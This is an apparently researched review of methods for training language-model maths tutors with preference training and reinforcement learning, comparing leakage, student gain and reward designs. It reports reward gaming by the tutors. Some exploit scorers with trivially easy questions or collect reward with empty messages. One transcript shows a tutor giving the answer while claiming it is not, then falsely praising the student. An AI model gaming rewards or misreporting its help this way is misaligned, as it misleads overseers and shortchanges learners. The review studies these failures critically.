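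The researchers measured how often the models' records matched GPT-4's on unseen conversations. DPO raised the average match rate from 64% to 77% for Llama, from 65% to 74% for Mistral, and from 23% to 73% for Zephyr, which had learned little from imitation. The imitation-only Llama model's match rate also fell from 75% to 60% by the eighth round of a conversation, while the preference-trained version stayed at around 75%. The comparison somewhat favours preference training, because those models were trained on another 600 conversations that the imitation-only models never saw.

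The researchers' comparison of hints with direct solutions bears more directly on giving answers. It used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a piece of text is to a model, with lower values for more probable text. For Mistral, the results were as follows:

| Training stage | Perplexity of a hint | Perplexity of a direct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before tutoring training | 2.11 | 2.06 |
| After imitation | 2.06 | 5.51 |
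| After imitation and DPO | 1.86 | 5.49 |

The untuned model was only slightly biased towards the solution. Imitation made the solution much less likely, and DPO then made hints somewhat more likely. The pattern for Llama was similar, and only Zephyr moved noticeably further from direct solutions under DPO. If the aim is only to stop a model from volunteering solutions, training it to imitate a tutor that withholds them may achieve most of that aim. The stronger reason to train on preferences is that they can help the model choose among replies that all withhold the answer.

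### Ranking replies by what the student does next

Scarlatos and colleagues wanted the ranking to depend on the student as well as on the tutor's style. At each point in the MathDial conversations, they gathered four possible replies. One was the teacher's own message, and GPT-4o wrote another with the grading criteria in its prompt. Two small Llama models wrote the others from a generic instruction to act as a maths tutor. The researchers included the smaller Llama mainly to supply bad examples.

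Each tutor reply received two scores. The model LLMKT predicted the probability that the student's next message would be correct, given the conversation so far and the skills the tutor's question required. When LLMKT compares a turn that led to a correct student answer with one that did not, it gives the first a higher probability about 76% of the time. GPT-4o separately judged whether the reply was accurate, helped the student progress, identified the error, offered a hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the student, then gave it an overall mark out of 10.

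The researchers rescaled the mark to between 0 and 1 and averaged it with the predicted probability. When two replies differed by more than 0.1, they became a training pair. This produced 9,662 pairs. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GPT-4o's replies and then applied DPO. They tested the result on 3,101 tutor turns from 588 other conversations:

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct reply | Teaching score out of 10 | Withholds final answer |
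|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers in MathDial | 0.45 | 6.97 | 97% |
| GPT-4o, prompted with the criteria | 0.49 | 9.40 | 99% |
| Llama, prompted with the criteria | 0.43 | 7.20 | 94% |
| Llama, imitating the teachers | 0.47 | 4.73 | 90% |
| Llama, imitating GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 | 99% |
| Llama, imitating GPT-4o, then DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 | 99% |

After DPO, a small model matched GPT-4o on the teaching score and scored well above it on predicted student success. DPO made no difference to how often the model withheld answers, which imitation training had already raised to 99%. The gain came from the model's questions, which more often set the student a small, concrete task they were likely to manage.

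The developer can change how much weight each of the two scores gets. In a test on 500 turns, giving more weight to the student's predicted success generally raised that score and lowered the teaching score. Predicted success stopped rising once its weight passed three-quarters of the total.

Scarlatos and colleagues use an example to show which kinds of reply rank higher. A trader buys strawberries at 50 dollars a dozen and sells them at 30 dollars a half dozen. The student has worked out that each dozen sells for 60 dollars but calls this the profit. The teacher replied that the profit isn't 60 dollars because the strawberries cost money to buy, and told the student to try again. LLMKT gave this reply a 0.33 chance of success, and GPT-4o rated it 4 out of 10. GPT-4o's own reply worked out the profit on a half dozen and left the student to calculate the total. LLMKT gave it a 0.59 chance,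 and GPT-4o rated it 10. The model trained with DPO asked what 50 divided by 2 is, and its reply received 0.84 from LLMKT and 10 from GPT-4o.

The teacher's message arguably fits this student best. It points to the cost the student has overlooked and leaves the student to subtract it. The tuned model's question is about the price of a half dozen, which the student doesn't need, and already reduces the work to a division. A student could answer "25" without realising that profit means income minus cost. Both language models' replies earned full marks for teaching, so the scoring rule would rate the easier question higher, at 0.92 to 0.80.

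Scarlatos and colleagues say that most of the tuned model's questions require more than arithmetic. They cite a question about how long it takes to download 200 gigabytes at 2 gigabytes a minute, where the student has to decide what to do with the two numbers. They do not report how often the questions require only arithmetic.

The rise from 0.49 to 0.65 also needs some caution because LLMKT supplied both the training signal and the test. Its predictions are about MathDial's students, whom GPT-3.5 played, so the figure is little evidence of how children would do. Two university students also ranked replies at 50 points in 10 conversations by how likely they were to lead to a correct answer. On average, they put the tuned model ahead of both GPT-4o and the teachers. But their rankings had a correlation of only 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relationship, so their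 average is weak support for the predictor.

### Training against particular faults

Petukhova and colleagues built their preference pairs by matching good tutor replies with deliberately flawed versions. They used language models' wrong solutions to maths problems as the students' work. GPT-5 wrote a suitable tutor's reply to each solution, and GPT-4.1 then wrote five worse versions of that reply, each with a different fault: a factual error, failure to identify the mistake, a response to something other than the main misconception, the final answer given away, or confusing wording. The 5,878 wrong solutions yielded 29,390 pairs.

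Because each pair isolates one fault, the developer can see which faults the model is learning to avoid and add examples of those it still makes. The tuned Qwen3-8B often copied a wrong number from the problem or the student's work, so the researchers made another 20,000 pairs in which the worse reply contained an altered number, and ran DPO again. The share of factually correct replies rose from 60% to 70%. GPT-5 reached 96%, but it also judged the replies.

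The method also made replies to students who had solved the problem correctly less accurate. In the version of Qwen3-8B that saw only the dialogue, DPO raised the share of factually correct replies to wrong solutions from 21.5% to 42.2%, but lowered the share for correct solutions from 69.1% to 54.1%. The preference pairs contained only wrong solutions, so the model may have learned to find errors where there were none. GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model, showed a larger drop with correct students, from 92.5% to 63.2%, even though it received the solution and was told that the student was right.

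Ten people, mostly graduate students in language technology, then compared replies in pairs. They preferred the imitation-trained Qwen model to the untrained one in 67.6% of comparisons, but preferred the version with DPO to the imitation-trained one in only 35.3%. Raters could also call two replies equally good or equally poor, so the remaining 64.7% may include ties. Imitation training produced the clearest improvement in these ratings.

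The DPO version won 54.3% of comparisons against GPT-5. Raters most often rejected GPT-5's replies because the replies revealed the final answer and gave the student less support for reasoning. A much smaller model can therefore compete with a far more capable one on this task, at least when it is given the correct solution and judged on a single reply.

### Beyond the next reply

Most of these methods score a reply without knowing how the conversation will end, so they can reward a tutor for giving away the answer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors* points out that such a tutor may be the best one for a single turn. Scoring a tutor's reply by whether the student is predicted to answer correctly does little to prevent this, since students can easily be correct after being told what to do. The leading question "A quarter of 36 is 9,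 so what is 36 minus 9?" would probably score well on this measure.

A teaching rubric can penalise such a question only if its criteria cover the decisive step. The rubric that Scarlatos and colleagues used covers whether the tutor withheld the *final* answer, and the question about 36 minus 9 does withhold it. The problem also builds up over a conversation, because ten small questions in a row may each look like reasonable help while the tutor decides every step and the student only does the sums.

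One possible response is to improve the judging of single turns. *TACT* (2026), on English tutoring, adds reinforcement learning after imitation because copying teachers does not directly train the model to choose a suitable teaching move. The model writes several replies to the same conversation, and a judge scores each one after seeing the teacher's reply and the type of move the teacher made. The judge also flags replies that leak the answer or give too much help. This makes the choice of move part of the training, but the judge still scores each reply before the student has responded.

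Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pedagogical Principles*, instead base preferences partly on what happens later in the conversation. According to Adak and colleagues, the method estimates what a reply contributes by simulating how the conversation would continue after it. For the pencil problem, one could simulate several conversations that continue from the question about the four friends and several that continue from the question about 36 minus 9. If the simulated student corrected the whole solution more often after the question about the friends, that question would become the preferred reply, even if both questions usually got a correct answer straight away.

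A prediction about the next message gives the model feedback at every turn, but the model can learn to exploit the predictor by asking easier questions. The outcome of a whole dialogue is closer to a tutor's goal, but it is noisier and depends on a simulated student behaving realistically over many turns instead of one. A simulated student that recovers from every mistake after two hints would make almost any line of questioning look effective. And if success means only that the student solves the problem by the end, a tutor can still succeed by giving the answer.

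Training on stored pairs is also limited because other tutors wrote the conversations before training began, so the model learns which reply is better only at points those tutors reached. Once the model starts tutoring, its own questions shape what the student writes, which may lead to situations the pairs don't cover. Reinforcement learning on whole dialogues exposes the model to those situations during training, and researchers have since compared this method with imitation and DPO on the same base model.

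## Reinforcement learning that rewards solving the tutored problem

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on its own conversations with a simulated student. They used only maths problems with known answers, with no human-written dialogues or ratings. One training run took about two days on four graphics processors and cost roughly $400. Later papers call the method TutorRL, after *TutorRL-7B*, the version of the tutor the researchers released.

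### One round of training

The tutor starts out as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which stays the same throughout training. It is instructed to act like a student, let the teacher guide it, and expect a test at the end.

The problems come from BigMath, a large collection. The researchers kept problems that have a single number as the answer and that the student solved in between 1% and 60% of its attempts. They used 10,000 for training and 500 for testing. On average, the student answered about 25% correctly and the untuned tutor 66%. The tutor sees the problem but not the solution, so it often has to teach problems it can't reliably solve.

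For each problem, training goes through these steps:

1. The program picks at random whether the student opens with an attempt or the tutor speaks first.
2. The two models talk for up to 16 turns, counting both sides. The tutor's instructions forbid it to reveal the answer, and it can end the conversation early.
3. The program repeats this until it has eight separate dialogues about the same problem.
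4. After each dialogue, the student writes a full solution eight times with the conversation still in view. The share of correct answers is the dialogue's success score.
5. A model judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accepts or rejects each dialogue.
6. Training makes the tutor's words more probable if they come from a dialogue with an above-average reward, and less probable if they come from one with a below-average reward.

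The updated tutor then conducts the next set of dialogues. Training adjusts only the tutor's words, and the student's messages serve as context.

The judge reads each dialogue four times, twice for leakage and twice for helpfulness, and a single rejection fails it. Under the leakage criteria, a tutor may confirm correct reasoning, correct mistakes and clarify ideas, but may not state the answer at the start or walk through the solution without engaging the student. The helpfulness criteria mostly concern style. They rule out long or incomplete messages, mixed languages, and tutors who talk much more than the student. Neither set of criteria covers whether the tutor's questions address the student's mistake.

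### How the reward weighs telling against scaffolding

The reward for a dialogue combines the success score with the judge's verdict:

reward = success + (acceptance − 1) × λ

Acceptance is 1 if the dialogue passes and 0 if it fails, and the developer chooses the penalty λ (lambda). The reward is the dialogue's success score, minus λ if the dialogue is rejected.

Suppose that in the pencil problem, a tutor that says "Maya has 27 left" gets an average success score of 0.9, but the judge rejects the dialogue. A tutor that asks about the four friends gets 0.6, and the judge accepts. With λ at 0, the rewards equal these scores, so training favours telling. With λ at 0.75, the rejection lowers the reward for telling to 0.15. The two rewards are equal at λ = 0.3, and scaffolding has the higher reward at any larger value.

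The break-even point depends on the problem. If the student is so lost that scaffolding succeeds only 10% of the time, λ has to exceed 0.8 for scaffolding to earn the higher reward. The maximum success score is 1, so when λ is above 1, any accepted dialogue earns more than any rejected one, even if the student then fails every attempt. These figures leave out some small adjustments for form, such as a bonus of 0.1 for ending a conversation early.

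The conflict arises because the student can still read the tutor's words during the retest. Macina, Kapur and Sachan point out that a tutor can then raise the success score by stating the solution for the student to copy. They later changed the test to remove this incentive. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also acknowledge that a later test on related problems would measure learning better.

### Comparing eight dialogues with one another

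A success score of 0.4 may be excellent for a hard problem and poor for an easy one. Group-relative policy optimisation, a training method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, deals with this by comparing attempts at the same problem. For each dialogue, it calculates an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread. Training makes the tutor's words in that dialogue more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

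If the tutor tells the answer in four of the eight pencil dialogues and scaffolds in the other four, with the same scores as before, the advantage of each approach depends on λ. With λ at 0, the reward is 0.9 for telling and 0.6 for scaffolding. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so telling gets an advantage of +1 and scaffolding −1. With λ at 0.75, the reward is 0.15 for telling and still 0.6 for scaffolding. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.225, so telling gets −1 and scaffolding +1.

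An older method, proximal policy optimisation, uses a second model to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that this second model is usually about as large as the one being trained, and that the final reward is hard to predict from a partly written answer. Using the group average makes the second model unnecessary. Training also limits how far each update can move the model and slightly penalises drift from the original model.

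If the judge rejects all eight dialogues in a group, every reward falls by λ and so does the average they are compared with, so the penalty cancels out. The tutor then learns only from the differences in student success, which may favour the dialogue that gave away the most. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tested a "hard" version, in which every rejected dialogue receives −λ regardless of the student's success. If the judge rejects all eight in this version, their rewards are equal and the tutor learns nothing from comparing them.

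Every word the tutor writes in a dialogue gets the same advantage, so a useless question in a successful conversation becomes more probable along with the good ones. Useless questions should appear about as often in bad conversations as in good ones, so this effect should average out over many dialogues, but that takes a lot of data. *UCO* (2025) describes a tutor that also learns from groups of dialogues but receives a score at every turn from another model that evaluates the student's understanding. The method still adds up these scores before comparing the dialogues.

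### Success and leakage at different penalties

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on the 500 held-out problems. The solve-rate gain is how many percentage points more often the student solved a problem after the dialogue than before it. A different model, Gemma3-27B, judged leakage. The teaching score, which can be negative, comes from a scoring model that was not used in training.

| Tutor | Solve-rate gain | Conversations with leaks | Teaching score |
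|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Imitation | 8.9 | 36.0% | −0.3 |
| Preference training | 16.4 | 35.6% | 0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| λ = 1.0, hard version | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
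| GPT-4o, prompted | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 1.5 | 2.6% | 5.9 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

With no penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in almost nine out of ten conversations, despite still being instructed not to. The student then solved about 60% of the problems. A tutor that mostly gives answers is limited by how many problems it can solve itself, and the untuned tutor could solve 66%.

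With the penalty weight λ at 0.75, the tutor leaked about a third as often as the untuned model, and the student's gain was more than twice as large. Among the trained versions, there was a trade-off between leaking less and improving the student's gain. The version that leaked least with the ordinary reward produced a gain 15 points smaller than the version trained without a penalty.

However, leakage doesn't fall steadily as λ rises. It rises from 10.6% at 0.75 to 18.4% at 1.0, then falls to 15.1% and 5.4%. The solve-rate gain is also higher at 1.25 than at 0.75. With 500 test problems, chance variation in the test alone is unlikely to explain a difference in leakage of almost eight points. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues warn that this kind of training can be unstable. The results are good evidence that a penalty matters but weak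 evidence for any particular value of λ.

The absolute rates also depend on how researchers test for leaks. Macina, Kapur and Sachan later found leaks in 83% of TutorRL-7B's conversations and 93% of the untuned model's.

For the imitation and preference versions, the researchers generated conversations in advance for 30% of the problems. The imitation version learned from about 14,000 samples that the judges had accepted. The preference version learned from 36,000 pairs of whole conversations, using an extension of DPO. Both leaked more than the untuned model, possibly because the training judge, a smaller model than the test judge, accepted conversations that contained leaks.

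Imitation reduced leakage for Scarlatos and colleagues, although their examples came from a much stronger tutor and they counted only final answers as leaks. The comparison by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore doesn't show that imitation generally increases leakage. It shows that, with the same judges and the same kind of simulated dialogue, the model became a better tutor when it kept generating new conversations during training.

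### Answer fragments

Tutors trained with low penalties raised the success score without teaching much. In one example with λ at 0, the tutor suggests breaking the problem down together and then solves the entire equation in its first message. In other conversations, low-penalty tutors left the student only a fragment of the answer to work out, such as "2+3=?", much like the question about 36 minus 9.

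An answer fragment can score well under this reward because the student writes the correct number and all the steps are in the conversation when the student takes the retest. The leakage criteria forbid solving key steps without involving the student, but a fragment does involve the student, if barely. If the judge accepts the fragment, the tutor receives no penalty, however high λ is.

One transcript from the tutor with λ at 0.75 comes close to this, though Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present it as good guidance. In the problem, someone presses a calculator's square-root key instead of the square key and gets 9, and the student has to find what the right key would have shown. The tutor says that the original number must be 9² and asks the student to calculate it. When the student answers 81, the tutor states that 81 is also the final answer, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and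 asks the original question again. The student repeats 81, and the tutor praises the student for working it out alone.

The tutor supplied the key step and stated its final answer before asking for it. That answer, 81, is also wrong, because 81 squared is 6,561. One transcript can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates why the reward needs a success score as well as a judge, since a student who repeats 81 in the retest earns the tutor no reward. When the researchers removed the success score, leakage fell to 3.4%, but the student gained only 7.6 points, less than with the untuned model.

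### Effects on the tutor's own maths

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tested the tutors on three general benchmarks: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH500, which consists of harder competition problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen2.5-7B | 77.9 | 86.8 | 75.4 |
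| Imitation | 79.3 | 79.5 | 66.0 |
| Preference training | 78.0 | 87.0 | 76.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, hard version | 77.3 | 86.1 | 73.6 |
| Hard version with private reasoning | 77.1 | 85.3 | 76.8 |

Imitation lowered the model's score by 7.3 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on MATH500. Preference training left its scores almost unchanged, and reinforcement learning lowered most of them slightly. A version of SocraticLM built on Qwen's specialised maths model scored 4.9 points lower on GSM8K than that model.

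The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning preserves reasoning ability better than imitation. But the only version in this table is the hard one, which was not among the best tutors. On MathTutorBench, a separate set of tests for tutoring models, the untuned model solved 87% of the problems. The tutor with λ at 0.75 solved 79%, hardly better than the imitation version's 77%, while the tutor with λ at 1.25 solved 83%. The version that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues single out as balanced therefore became noticeably worse at solving problems.

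The imitation run also used a learning rate 40 times that of reinforcement learning. The learning rate sets how much the model changes at each training step, so some of the damage may come from the higher rate and not from imitation itself.

The reinforcement-trained tutors asked better questions according to the teaching score, but they were no better at finding a student's mistake, which the same benchmark also tests. The untuned model scored 0.39 out of 1 for locating mistakes, the tutors with penalties scored 0.35 or 0.36, and the imitation version scored 0.45. But the imitation version's score for judging whether a solution was correct fell from 0.63 to 0.27.

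### Did LearnLM withhold too much?

Google's LearnLM models had the highest teaching scores and leaked answers least, but the student barely improved. LearnLM 2.0 Flash leaked the answer in 0.9% of conversations and raised the student's solve rate by 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may avoid leaks too strictly, which makes it less effective when a student needs more direct guidance.

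TutorRL's results give this reading some support. With λ at 1.5, the tutor leaked in only 5.4% of conversations, yet the student gained 21.2 points, so a low leakage rate can come with more than a tiny gain. But that tutor had been trained with this student and this test for hundreds of updates, whereas LearnLM had not been trained with either.

LearnLM may also have been following its instructions closely, which was an aim of its training. The tutoring prompt forbade revealing the answer and made no exception for students who were stuck. In the retest, the student could reuse anything the tutor had said, so a tutor that mostly asked questions left the student less to copy, however good its questions were. The small gain may mean that LearnLM gave too little help, but it could also mean that the test favours tutors that tell students more.

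### Rewarding the tutor's private reasoning

Some TutorRL versions reason before each message in text that no one else in the dialogue sees. In one example about rolling two dice, the tutor notes in this text that the student has made a wrong assumption about the greatest possible distance from the origin, and plans to guide the student to check it. The visible message then asks the student to recheck that distance.

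Private reasoning raised the hard version's solve-rate gain from 12.6 to 20.5 points, but lowered the gain from 21.2 to 17.0 points with the ordinary reward and λ at 1.5. Leakage rose slightly in both cases, while the teaching scores improved.

Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, asked whether a reward for the reasoning itself would help. They used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, the same simulated student, and this reward:

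reward = success + (acceptance − 1) × 0.75 + (reasoning score − 0.6) × 0.3

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scores the tutor's reasoning from 0 to 1. The score depends on whether the tutor takes account of the student's level and likely misconceptions, plans a teaching strategy, connects concepts, and focuses on the student's understanding. It can raise the reward by at most 0.12 or lower it by at most 0.18, while a rejected dialogue lowers the reward by 0.75. The reasoning score therefore matters most when dialogues are otherwise similar.

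The researchers also varied the tutor's prompt. One version was generic. The other followed the mathematician George Pólya's four steps: understand the problem, devise a plan, carry it out and look back. They tested all the combinations:

| Prompt and reward | Solve-rate gain | Leak rate | Judged helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt, no reasoning reward | 28.1 | 18.0% | 73.0% |
| Generic prompt, reasoning reward | 28.4 | 18.2% | 76.4% |
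| Pólya prompt, no reasoning reward | 27.5 | 21.4% | 76.6% |
| Pólya prompt, reasoning reward | 29.4 | 17.2% | 77.6% |

With the generic prompt, the reasoning reward changed almost nothing except the helpfulness rating. With the Pólya prompt, it reduced leakage by about four points, but much of that reduction offset an increase caused by the prompt. Compared with the simplest version, the full method raised the solve-rate gain by 1.3 points and lowered leakage by 0.8. These differences could easily come from variation between runs, since results for neighbouring values of λ in the TutorRL study differed by far more. GPT-4o-mini also judged the dialogues in both training and testing, which may inflate the scores of all four versions.

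A more basic problem with rewarding private reasoning is that the student never reads it, so it can help only by improving the visible message. A model could learn to write plans that the judge scores highly while its questions to the student stay much the same.

Lee and colleagues report a much larger effect from reasoning itself. Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't reason privately, gained 12.0 points with 30.0% leakage. But this is a different and older model, and the results list no reward for it. Its scores almost match those of the untuned Qwen2.5-7B in the TutorRL study, so the comparison may reflect the choice of model and the lack of training as much as the lack of reasoning. Lee and colleagues also don't report how well the DeepSeek model tutored before training, so it's unclear how much reinforcement learning added.

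All four trained versions improved on a benchmark for teachers, even though they had trained only on maths dialogues. Their accuracy on questions about classroom decisions rose from 15.8% to between 53% and 55%. The version without a reasoning reward or the Pólya prompt improved the most, so neither can explain the improvement.

Lee and colleagues also tested several large commercial and open models on the same task using only a prompt. With the Pólya prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 raised the student's solve rate by 34 points, and the judge found no leaks. DeepSeek-V3.2 achieved 39 points with 11% leakage. The trade-off in the TutorRL results may therefore be due more to the tutor's small size than to tutoring itself, because a more capable model can more easily find a question that helps without giving the solution away. Capability was not always enough, though, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised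 the solve rate by only 8 points and leaked 40% of the time. The judge also rated only 44% of GPT-5.2's replies as helpful.

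## Reinforcement learning that tests the student on a new problem

TutorRL's retest lets the student copy from the conversation, so Macina, Kapur and Sachan argue that telling is the easiest way for a tutor to score well. A tutor that scaffolds has to find the student's mistake, ask a question that addresses it, and get useful replies over several turns, while one that tells only has to write out the solution once. A penalty can cancel this advantage, but the developer has to find a size that works.

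Macina, Kapur and Sachan's training recipe, Eduardo, instead tests the student on a new problem and hides everything the tutor said. A tutor that leaks the solution or makes a false statement gets a fixed penalty, however well the student does. The researchers used the recipe to train four Qwen models with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters (4B, 9B, 14B and 27B). The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as in TutorRL.

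### A new problem with the tutor's words hidden

The test uses a near-transfer problem, which has the same solution structure as the tutored one but different numbers or a different story. For the pencil problem, it might ask how many marbles Sam has left after buying five bags of 8 and giving away a fifth. The answer is 32, so remembering the pencil answer, 27, doesn't help. A student who still takes "a quarter" to mean "four" would probably take "a fifth" to mean "five" and answer 35.

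Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a variant of each original problem, then solved it in a fresh conversation without seeing the intended answer. The researchers kept the variant only if the two answers matched. They also had the student attempt both problems 16 times, and rejected variants that were too easy or differed too much in difficulty from the original. In the resulting dataset of 8,671 pairs, the student solves about 29% of the originals and 28% of the variants.

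Some variants are very similar to the original problem. One original is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and its variant is to do the same for 34,034. The answers are 53 and 50, but the numbers share four of their five prime factors, so a student who can see the first factorisation has already done most of the second. Solving the variant is better evidence of learning than repeating the original answer, but it doesn't show that the student could solve a different kind of problem.

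Before the test, the program replaces each tutor message with a note that the message is hidden, so the student sees only its own messages and the new problem. The student can still read any reasoning it wrote, such as "36 ÷ 4 = 9, so a quarter is 9, not 4" in answer to the question about the four friends. It has nothing useful to read if the tutor wrote "Maya has 27 left" and it replied "OK, thanks".

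If the tutor writes out the solution and the student repeats each step, hiding the tutor's messages does not remove those steps from the student's own messages. In terms of the ICAP framework, the test separates passive students from the rest, but it does not distinguish students who copy steps from those who construct their own.

### The gain and the two gates

The reward starts from a normalised gain, which is the student's improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

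gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) ÷ (1 − solve rate before)

If the student solves the new problem in 40% of attempts before the conversation and 55% after it, the solve rate rises by 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, so the gain is 0.25. The same rise from 80% would give a gain of 0.75, because the rate could rise by at most 20 points.

The tutor receives this gain only if the conversation passes two pass-or-fail conditions, which the researchers call gates. A model judge, Qwen3.6-27B, votes three times on each gate, and the majority decides. If the conversation fails either gate, the reward is −0.2, a fixed penalty like the one in TutorRL's "hard" version. If the tutor in the example had leaked the solution, it would therefore have received −0.2 instead of 0.25, even if the leak had enabled the student to solve the new problem every time.

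The leakage gate is stricter than TutorRL's criteria. It rejects a tutor that states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lays out the whole solution and leaves only arithmetic. Phrasing the step as a question makes no difference, so "A quarter of 36 is 9, so what is 36 minus 9?" would fail because the tutor has already performed the key step. The tutor may name a method once the student has made an attempt, and it may demonstrate the idea on a different example. For instance, it can show a stuck student how to find a quarter of 20 sweets without losing its reward.

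The other gate mainly checks correctness. It rejects tutors that make false statements, confirm a wrong step, or leave a student's mistake unaddressed. It also rejects tutors that ask the student to repeat their words or never engage with the problem.

A positive gain counts for less when the tutor's messages are long. The tutor has a budget of 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each visible message and 512 for the private reasoning before it. If every message in a conversation is 300 tokens long, a positive gain counts half as much.

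### Blocking the answer before the student sees it

*Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another method to keep the tutor from gaining reward by giving the answer. It still tests the student on the original problem with the conversation in view, but a checker reads each tutor message first. If the message contains the final answer, the student never receives it, and the tutor gets a scripted complaint instead. The leak cannot raise the student's score, so the reward needs no penalty for it. However, the checker allows partial solutions, so the question about 36 minus 9 would still reach the student.

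Sherpa also blocks messages that don't suit the simulated student's assigned preference. For example, one student wants to know why a step is valid, and another wants to see how the current step fits into the whole solution. The tutor has to work out the preference from the complaints.

This training raised the students' average accuracy from 48.6% with the untuned tutor to 69.0%. Without tutoring, it was 36%. A version trained only with a student without preferences reached 52.0%, about the same as TutorRL's method on the same base model (52.7%). Some of the advantage comes from learning to satisfy the preference filter, because tutors without that training lose more turns to blocked messages. But the version trained with varied students also did better with the student that had no preferences (76.2% against 63.1%), and the filter cannot directly explain that difference.

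### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each part of Eduardo contributes, Macina, Kapur and Sachan trained the 4B model three more times, leaving out a different part each time. They tested each version with the training student on 494 new problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored whole dialogues for teaching quality, and a separate scoring model compared the tutor's replies with those of the teachers in MathDial.

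| Version of the 4B tutor | Gain on the new problem | Conversations with leaks | Teaching score out of 5 | Preferred to MathDial's teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 3.18 | 65% |
| Trained on the original problem's retest | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 | 56% |

Without the gates, the tutor leaked about twice as often, and the student gained almost as much. The choice of test problems could easily explain the small difference in gain, but the difference in leakage is far too large for that.

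In the version in the third row, 27% of the tutor's messages reached the student empty because the private reasoning had used up the space, and 40% of conversations were cut short. The 13% is therefore not a success, and the experiment can't show how hiding the tutor's words affects leakage.

Testing the student on a new problem during training reduced leakage from 47% to 31% and improved both measures of teaching. The test was introduced to improve how well the student did on new problems, but it made no measurable difference to that. The evidence that it produces a better tutor therefore comes only from judges of the tutor's messages.

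The researchers trained each version only once, at one model size, and tested one saved copy of it. In the TutorRL study, results for neighbouring penalties differed by up to eight points. The 30-point effect of the gates is much larger than that, but the 16-point effect of the new problem is less certain. The researchers also did not train a version with the gates but without the other two changes, so the gates alone might account for much of the reduction in leakage.

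### Why the learning reward did not stop telling

The new test was supposed to remove the advantage of telling students the answer, but the version without gates still gave the answer away in most conversations. Macina, Kapur and Sachan explain that the student's gain levels off at about 0.24 whether the student constructs the answer or copies it. Telling and teaching now bring about the same reward, so reinforcement learning does little to move the model away from telling.

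Much of the gain seems to come from the student's own attempts. The student starts each conversation with its initial thoughts on the problem, which remain visible during the test. Having already worked on a similar problem may help it regardless of the tutor. The student gained 0.19 with the untuned 14B model, which gave away the solution in 98% of conversations, and 0.21 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so in 5%. During development, some tutors collected rewards by sending messages with no content while the student improved unaided.

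A human student who copies a solution may do worse on the next problem than one who works it out, and the reward was meant to detect that difference. The simulated student, however, can apparently reuse copied steps about as well as steps it worked out. Its parameters never change, so it can "learn" only through the text in its conversation, which can be equally useful wherever it came from. A learning reward can favour teaching only if the student learns more from being taught than from being told the solution. Since this student apparently doesn't, the gates had to make the reward favour teaching.

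### Leakage at different model sizes

The full recipe did not reduce leakage in every model:

| Model | Leaks before training | Leaks after training | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17%, not usable | 31% | 0.10, not usable | 0.25 |
| 9B | 23%, unreliable | 25% | 0.22, unreliable | 0.25 |
| 14B | 98% | 32% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 27B | 9% | 9% | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The 4B model appears to leak more after training, but 70% of the untuned model's messages reached the student empty. An empty message cannot give away an answer, so the untuned model's 17% leak rate reflects how often it failed to reply as much as how well it withheld solutions. About a fifth of the untuned 9B model's messages were also empty.

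Training greatly reduced the leak rate only for the 14B model. More than a quarter of that model's conversations before training were cut short, but this is very unlikely to have inflated its 98% leak rate, since a shorter conversation gives the tutor fewer chances to leak. The 27B model already leaked rarely with the tutoring prompt, and training did not change its rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash leaked in 5% and 7% of conversations without any training on this task. The trained 4B, 9B and 14B models leaked several times as often as the Gemini models, so a developer who mainly wants to prevent leaks may do better with a more capable model than with this training.

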